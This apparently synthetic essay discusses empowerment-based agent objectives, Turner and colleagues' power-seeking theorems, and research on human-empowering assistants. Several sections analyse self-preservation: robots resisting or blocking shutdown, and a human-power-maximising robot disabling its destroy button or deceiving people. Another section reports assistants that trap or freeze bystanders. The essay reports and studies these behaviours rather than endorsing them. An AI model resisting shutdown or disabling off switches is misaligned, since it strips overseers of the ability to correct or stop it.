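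That benefit depends on options being a good guide to survival, which they sometimes weren't in the food simulation. A robot that stays at a panel of light switches also has many options, but none is much use to it. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction that Salge co-wrote, described the measure more modestly, as a complement to other intrinsic motivations. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) said it was still unclear how well empowerment could serve as a general principle.

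*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* argues more broadly for placing one intrinsic objective above an agent's other goals. If every goal needs a higher goal to explain it, the explanations never end. A single permanent objective stops the regress, and drives such as thirst then become temporary means of serving it. But the regress would also stop if a programmer had chosen that objective, so the review explains how an agent's goals could fit together without showing whether the highest one belongs to the agent.

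Designers also choose a robot's sensors and movements, and these choices affect what it will value, as the block-building agents of Salge and colleagues showed. This is a weaker objection to the robot having concerns of its own than it seems, because no animal chose its eyes or legs, and a standard that ignored the body would suit an embodied agent poorly. The objection is stronger against choices that leave the body unchanged. A programmer can make the same robot pursue something else by changing the horizon from one turn to six, or by deciding that only some sensor readings count.

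### A guide to designing conditions

Guckelsberger and Salge also offer a reply that doesn't require building empowerment into an agent. Froese and Ziemke want designers to create only the conditions in which an agent can form itself, but they can't say which conditions those are. Designers could use empowerment to narrow the search by looking for environments that favour processes which happen to keep an agent's influence on its surroundings high, without specifying those processes. More specific drives, such as a need for warmth or a certain chemical, could then emerge.

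There is some evidence that empowerment can guide design in this way. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used it as the score in an evolutionary algorithm that developed an agent's sensors and actuators, with a limit on how much information the agent could process. The results suited the agent's situation, although nobody had specified what the sensors should detect or what the actuators should do. But evolving equipment for an agent is much easier than getting an agent to form itself. Empowerment is also the engineer's tool here, like the fitness score in Singh and colleagues' experiments. If an agent with its own concerns emerged, it would have them because of how it maintained itself, whether or not it calculated its empowerment.

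Guckelsberger and Salge, who made the proposal in 2016, have since become more cautious. In 2017, Guckelsberger and colleagues wrote that someone still had to build a physical agent that could counteract its own precarious existence. In 2018, Guckelsberger and Salge joined Biehl and colleagues in calling the 2016 claims "tentative", although the same paragraph refers to "the constitutive autonomy afforded by empowerment".

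Enactive writers have mostly turned to ideas other than empowerment. Kiverstein and colleagues, including Froese, used active inference and self-sustaining habits. Guckelsberger and colleagues had also considered the principle underlying active inference but found it unclear whether it could provide values for sense-making, and neither side has a machine that would settle the matter.

Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2025), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, raise a more basic doubt from within the tradition of Maturana and Varela. They accept that living things must keep obtaining energy to survive, but they don't think this justifies saying that living things have purposes or states that feel good or bad. In their view, a description of the physical processes neither requires such purposes nor supports them.

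They propose to start by measuring how far a system's next state depends on the system itself and how far on its environment. Like empowerment, this measures influence in terms of information, but the influence is on the system's own future instead of on its later sensor readings. They test the measure in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and conclude that this kind of self-determination is necessary for agency but not sufficient. If they are right about precariousness, maximising empowerment would not by itself give even a living cell concerns of its own.

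## What agents with their own concerns would mean for human control

A robot that maintains its empowerment has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whether or not empowerment gives it concerns of its own. A switched-off robot has zero empowerment, so Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that such a robot "would try to hinder an external force from shutting it down". They mention this only in passing, but it is a serious defect for the robot's owner.

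Froese and Ziemke's two requirements are supposed to make an agent's values its own, but they also give it reasons to resist correction, even if it isn't designed to seek empowerment. An agent that meets them has something to lose and acts to stay away from its limits, and a person reaching for the off switch brings those limits closer. Locking a door, removing an arm or rewriting the agent's preferences can also take away something it would act to keep.

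How strongly an empowerment-seeking robot resists shutdown depends on how far ahead it looks. A laundry robot that looks ten minutes ahead calculates that being shut down for the night would leave it with zero empowerment. If it looks ahead to the following afternoon and expects its owner to restart it in the morning, the same shutdown reduces its empowerment very little. A permanent shutdown would leave it with zero empowerment however far ahead it looks.

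### Why most goals favour staying on

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no concerns of its own. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that most reward functions create such a reason in many environments. Their theorems assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them fully, and that it follows an optimal policy, meaning one that earns as much reward as possible. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so rewards it collects only briefly don't affect that average.

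Suppose a robot can turn left and switch off for good, or turn right onto a landing. From the landing it must go to the kitchen or the bedroom, and it can stay in either room forever. Being switched off, being in the kitchen and being in the bedroom have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 per step, in some order.

| Off | Kitchen | Bedroom | Best choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left, to switch off |
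| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left, to switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right, to the landing |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right, to the landing |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right, to the landing |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right, to the landing |

Four of the six arrangements favour staying on. With nine rooms instead of two, nine arrangements in ten would.

The proof relies on symmetry. For any arrangement of rewards in which switching off is best, swapping the rewards for "off" and "kitchen" gives a matching arrangement in which staying on is best. The second room adds arrangements in which staying on is best that have no such match. Turner and colleagues generalise this to rearrangements of any reward function, and to environments where one choice leads to a larger set of lasting outcomes than another.

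They also define the *power* of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from it:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of the state under the best policy for reward function $R$, and the average is taken over many reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front converts the result to reward per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the power of "off" is 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state gives. The landing has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two such numbers.

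Power and empowerment are both high when the agent can bring about many futures. But an agent that maximises empowerment goes to the landing in all six rows of the table, because empowerment doesn't depend on the rewards. Over one move, its empowerment is 1 bit at the landing and zero at "off". With an ordinary reward, a designer can at least choose one of the two rows that favour shutdown.

Optimal agents don't always take the action that leads to more power. Suppose a robot can enter a hall directly or through a balcony, and can settle on the balcony or in either of two rooms off the hall. The balcony has a power of 3/4 because it leaves the robot three places to settle, while the hall leaves two and has a power of 2/3. But going to the balcony first is better only if the balcony is the best place to settle, which is true for a third of random reward functions. For the rest, it delays the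 robot's arrival at the best room. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with the same numbers.

### What the theorem doesn't prove

"Most" refers to a count of reward functions, but engineers don't choose reward functions at random. An engineer who wants a robot to accept shutdown can reward it for staying off after a command. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. The result also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. A robot that cared only about its next step would be equally likely to prefer "off" or the landing.

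It is harder to draw conclusions about trained policies than about optimal ones. An optimal policy for a laundry robot's reward might include blocking its off switch, but a robot that never encountered the switch in training would have had no opportunity to learn this. Turner and colleagues make a related point about power. It would be strange to say that a person who doesn't know the winning lottery number has the power to win, even though some policy picks the winning ticket. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, but state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

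Turner later extended part of the result to nearly optimal policies in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). If an agent's policies fall short of the best by at most 0.1 per step, the landing still has a power of at least 0.57 for it, while "off" has no more than 0.5, so the ranking holds. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also argued that decision procedures need not be optimal to show similar tendencies, as long as their choices change flexibly enough when someone changes their goal. Neither extension shows that a particular training method will produce an agent that resists shutdown.

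The theorem shows that an agent will tend to keep its own options open, but Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when this reduces others' options. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

### Empowerment in place of robot laws

If an agent that protects its own options is dangerous, it might help to have it protect people's options instead. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose this as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to avoid harming people, obey them and protect themselves, in that order of priority. Robots cannot reliably interpret a word like "harm", which even courts define differently, so Salge and Polani look for quantities that a robot could calculate from the effects of actions.

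| Asimov's requirement | What the robot would maintain instead |
|---|---|
| Don't harm people | The person's empowerment |
| Obey people | The influence of the person's actions on the robot |
| Protect yourself | The robot's own empowerment |

An injured person can do less, so a robot that maintained the person's empowerment would have a reason to prevent injuries, including kinds nobody had listed. It would also have a reason not to keep the person safe by locking them in a room.

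Salge and Polani don't think a kill switch is enough for safety. Cutting the power can cause harm if a robot is performing a vital function, or if it has to act to prevent an accident. For example, a robot lifting a patient out of bed should lower the patient before it stops. So some resistance to immediate shutdown is desirable, but only if the robot is right about the danger.

Asimov's laws have a fixed order of priority, but there is no such order for the three quantities when they conflict. For example, an owner who switches off a robot exercises influence over it but reduces its empowerment to zero, and someone has to decide which counts for more. Salge and Polani present their measures as heuristics secondary to the robot's main job, not as a complete account of ethical behaviour. They treat the robot as a tool and set aside robots designed as self-preserving life forms. A year earlier,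 Salge and Guckelsberger had argued that empowerment could help give an agent concerns of its own.

### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then goes in a direction the programmer didn't want. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that writing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

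The researchers trained the assistant on code that people had already written. For each training example, another language model estimated how likely each upcoming piece of code was, and the researchers kept the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Multiplying them in turn gives 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.29, so the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

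In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer of them, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. In tests on difficult problems, a simulated programmer succeeded nearly three times as often with this assistant as with one that had ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that an assistant can be more useful when it leaves decisions to its user. It is weaker evidence that empowerment works as a safety measure, because predictability is only a rough substitute for control, and the assistant had no opportunity to resist correction.

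### Counting the goals a person could reach

A person surrounded by a thousand unlabelled buttons has many possible actions but may be unable to get what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore measure how many goals a person could actually reach, allowing for mistakes and limited knowledge. With the setting they favour, a person's power in state $s$ is

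$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(s,g)^2$$

where $V(s,g)$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they tried. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25)$, or 0 bits. The square makes reliable options count for more.

The robot never tries to guess the person's goal. It combines everyone's power in a way that protects those with least, by summing $-2^{-W}$ over all the people involved, where $W$ is a person's power in bits, and then adjusting for changes over time. Before that adjustment, two people with 1 bit each give a total of −1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes −1, and no gain for the other can bring the total back up to −1, so the robot can't justify taking away a person's last choice by giving someone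 else more.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go. The test involved only one simulated person, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would treat a household.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the measure from a list of axioms and works out how a robot would behave in simple cases. In one case, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the worth of reaching the goal by 1%. The robot asks for one confirmation and then obeys, because this gives the person a discounted chance of 0.964 of getting what they want, compared with 0.89 if it obeys at once and 0.958 if it asks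 for two confirmations.

The same reasoning has a worrying result for off switches. If the robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either, it will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button. As a rough example, suppose the person has 3 bits of power with the robot's help and 1 bit without it, and each working button adds 1 bit. If the person pauses the robot a tenth of the time, the pause button adds 1 bit and takes away 0.2 bits on average. The destroy button also adds 1 bit, but if the person is likely to press it within a few months, they will probably soon be left with only 1 bit permanently. If the robot's help is valuable enough, or the person pauses it too often, the robot may disable the pause button as well.

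A robot can resist shutdown for the person's sake instead of its own. Heitzig and Potham list this among several side effects, along with deceiving people about how others will behave when correct beliefs would leave everyone worse off. They are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since the robot produces them only when they increase human power by its own measure. But people most need a button that destroys the robot when that measure is wrong, and a robot that overestimates its own helpfulness will have an especially strong incentive to disable the button. To limit people's dependence on the robot, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it assume a small chance that it will malfunction and start reducing human power. This assumption might also give the robot a reason to leave the button alone.

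### When help for one person costs another

The objective also depends on whose power counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that served one person without taking into account a bystander who shared the space. In a simulated grid of 25 squares, the user and the bystander each walked to a series of goals, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. One kind of assistant learned to raise the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it.

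Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities, and compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander's empowerment was below that random baseline.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant that raised the user's empowerment | Assistant that inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
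| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants parked on the bystander's goal or used boxes to create a bottleneck. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. In the last condition, the assistant that inferred goals repeatedly froze the bystander near the user. The other assistant had less reason to do so, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its calculating the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random.

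The 96% rate is the clearest result. The definition counts any drop in empowerment, so rates near 50% could mean that assistants helped bystanders about as often as they hurt them. The comparison with a random assistant also doesn't show whether the bystander would have been better off with no assistant. Still, assistants with the same abilities harmed bystanders at very different rates under different objectives, so the layouts alone didn't cause the harm.

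In a further set of 110 layouts, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula would protect a bystander's last choice more firmly than a simple sum, provided the robot counts the bystander as one of the people it serves.

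### Tools, mortal partners and social drives

One response to the tension is to build agents with nothing at stake, which wouldn't mind being switched off. This fits Salge and Polani's view of robots as tools, and Ma and Narayanan's "uncaring" algorithm shows that an agent can be capable without caring about anything. But the result of Turner and colleagues doesn't depend on whether anything matters to the agent. A robot that earns a point for every folded shirt, with no end to the task, gets more points by staying on, whether or not it cares about shirts.

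An agent without concerns of its own can therefore still be unsafe, but limiting its task can help. A robot folding one basket of laundry has little to gain from surviving until next year. The laundry robot of Amin and colleagues loses a point for each step until it finishes, so it would gain from an early shutdown if its designers didn't count shutdown as a failure. It is harder to keep the task this limited for an agent that must run a household for years.

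Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that machines that share human constraints could be aligned with people without imposing rules from outside. A robot that can run out of energy, for example, might understand hunger better than one that can't. They ask how people could trust an agent that has never had to keep itself going, and hope for trust based on a "shared appreciation for vulnerability and mortality".

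Yoshida and Man's simulations showed that an agent can understand a need without caring about it. Shared needs can also produce competition. In a power cut, a robot that depends on its battery and a patient who depends on a ventilator may need the same generator. People have enslaved one another even though they are all vulnerable and mortal.

In work from 2025 and 2026, Steven Byrnes takes a position between these two. He expects a powerful reinforcement learning agent without human-like social drives to be ruthless by default, but he doesn't think a body or a fear of death would supply those drives. He attributes these drives in people to particular parts of the brain's reward function, which make other people's suffering unpleasant and their approval rewarding. If researchers worked out how these parts operate, engineers could try to build something similar. An agent that wanted its users'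 approval might accept correction for the same reason a conscientious employee does.

Yoshida and Man gave their helpful agents a very simple drive of this kind, but they could define the partner's need as a number. A home robot has to learn what a person is and how to tell whether that person is doing well, and its drive may become directed at the wrong thing. A robot that found smiles rewarding might learn to make people smile without making them happy. Human social drives are also an unreliable model, since people who feel compassion for their friends often feel none for their enemies.

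Byrnes also thinks that people will need to be able to change such an agent's deepest desires with immediate effect. He concedes that an agent with desires about the future would, other things being equal, want to control those changes itself. A social drive built into the agent might weaken this motive, but nobody has shown that it would remove it.

### Whether shutting down an agent could wrong it

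If an agent had real concerns, its resistance to shutdown would raise a moral question as well as an engineering one. Christov-Moore and colleagues touch on this question when they ask how to teach a "what" to be a "who" whose own condition matters to it. They focus on whether such an agent could care for people, and say little about what people would owe it. But making machines vulnerable so that things can matter to them would, if it succeeded, create beings that people could harm. Switching one off for good, or rewriting its concerns to make it more obedient, might then wrong it.

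A robot's resistance to being switched off wouldn't by itself show that it had concerns of its own. It might block its off switch because its continued existence mattered to it, or only because being switched off would stop it earning points for shirts. Meeting Froese and Ziemke's two requirements would be better evidence, but they are not sufficient for concern, so the owner of a machine that met both would still not know whether switching it off harmed it.
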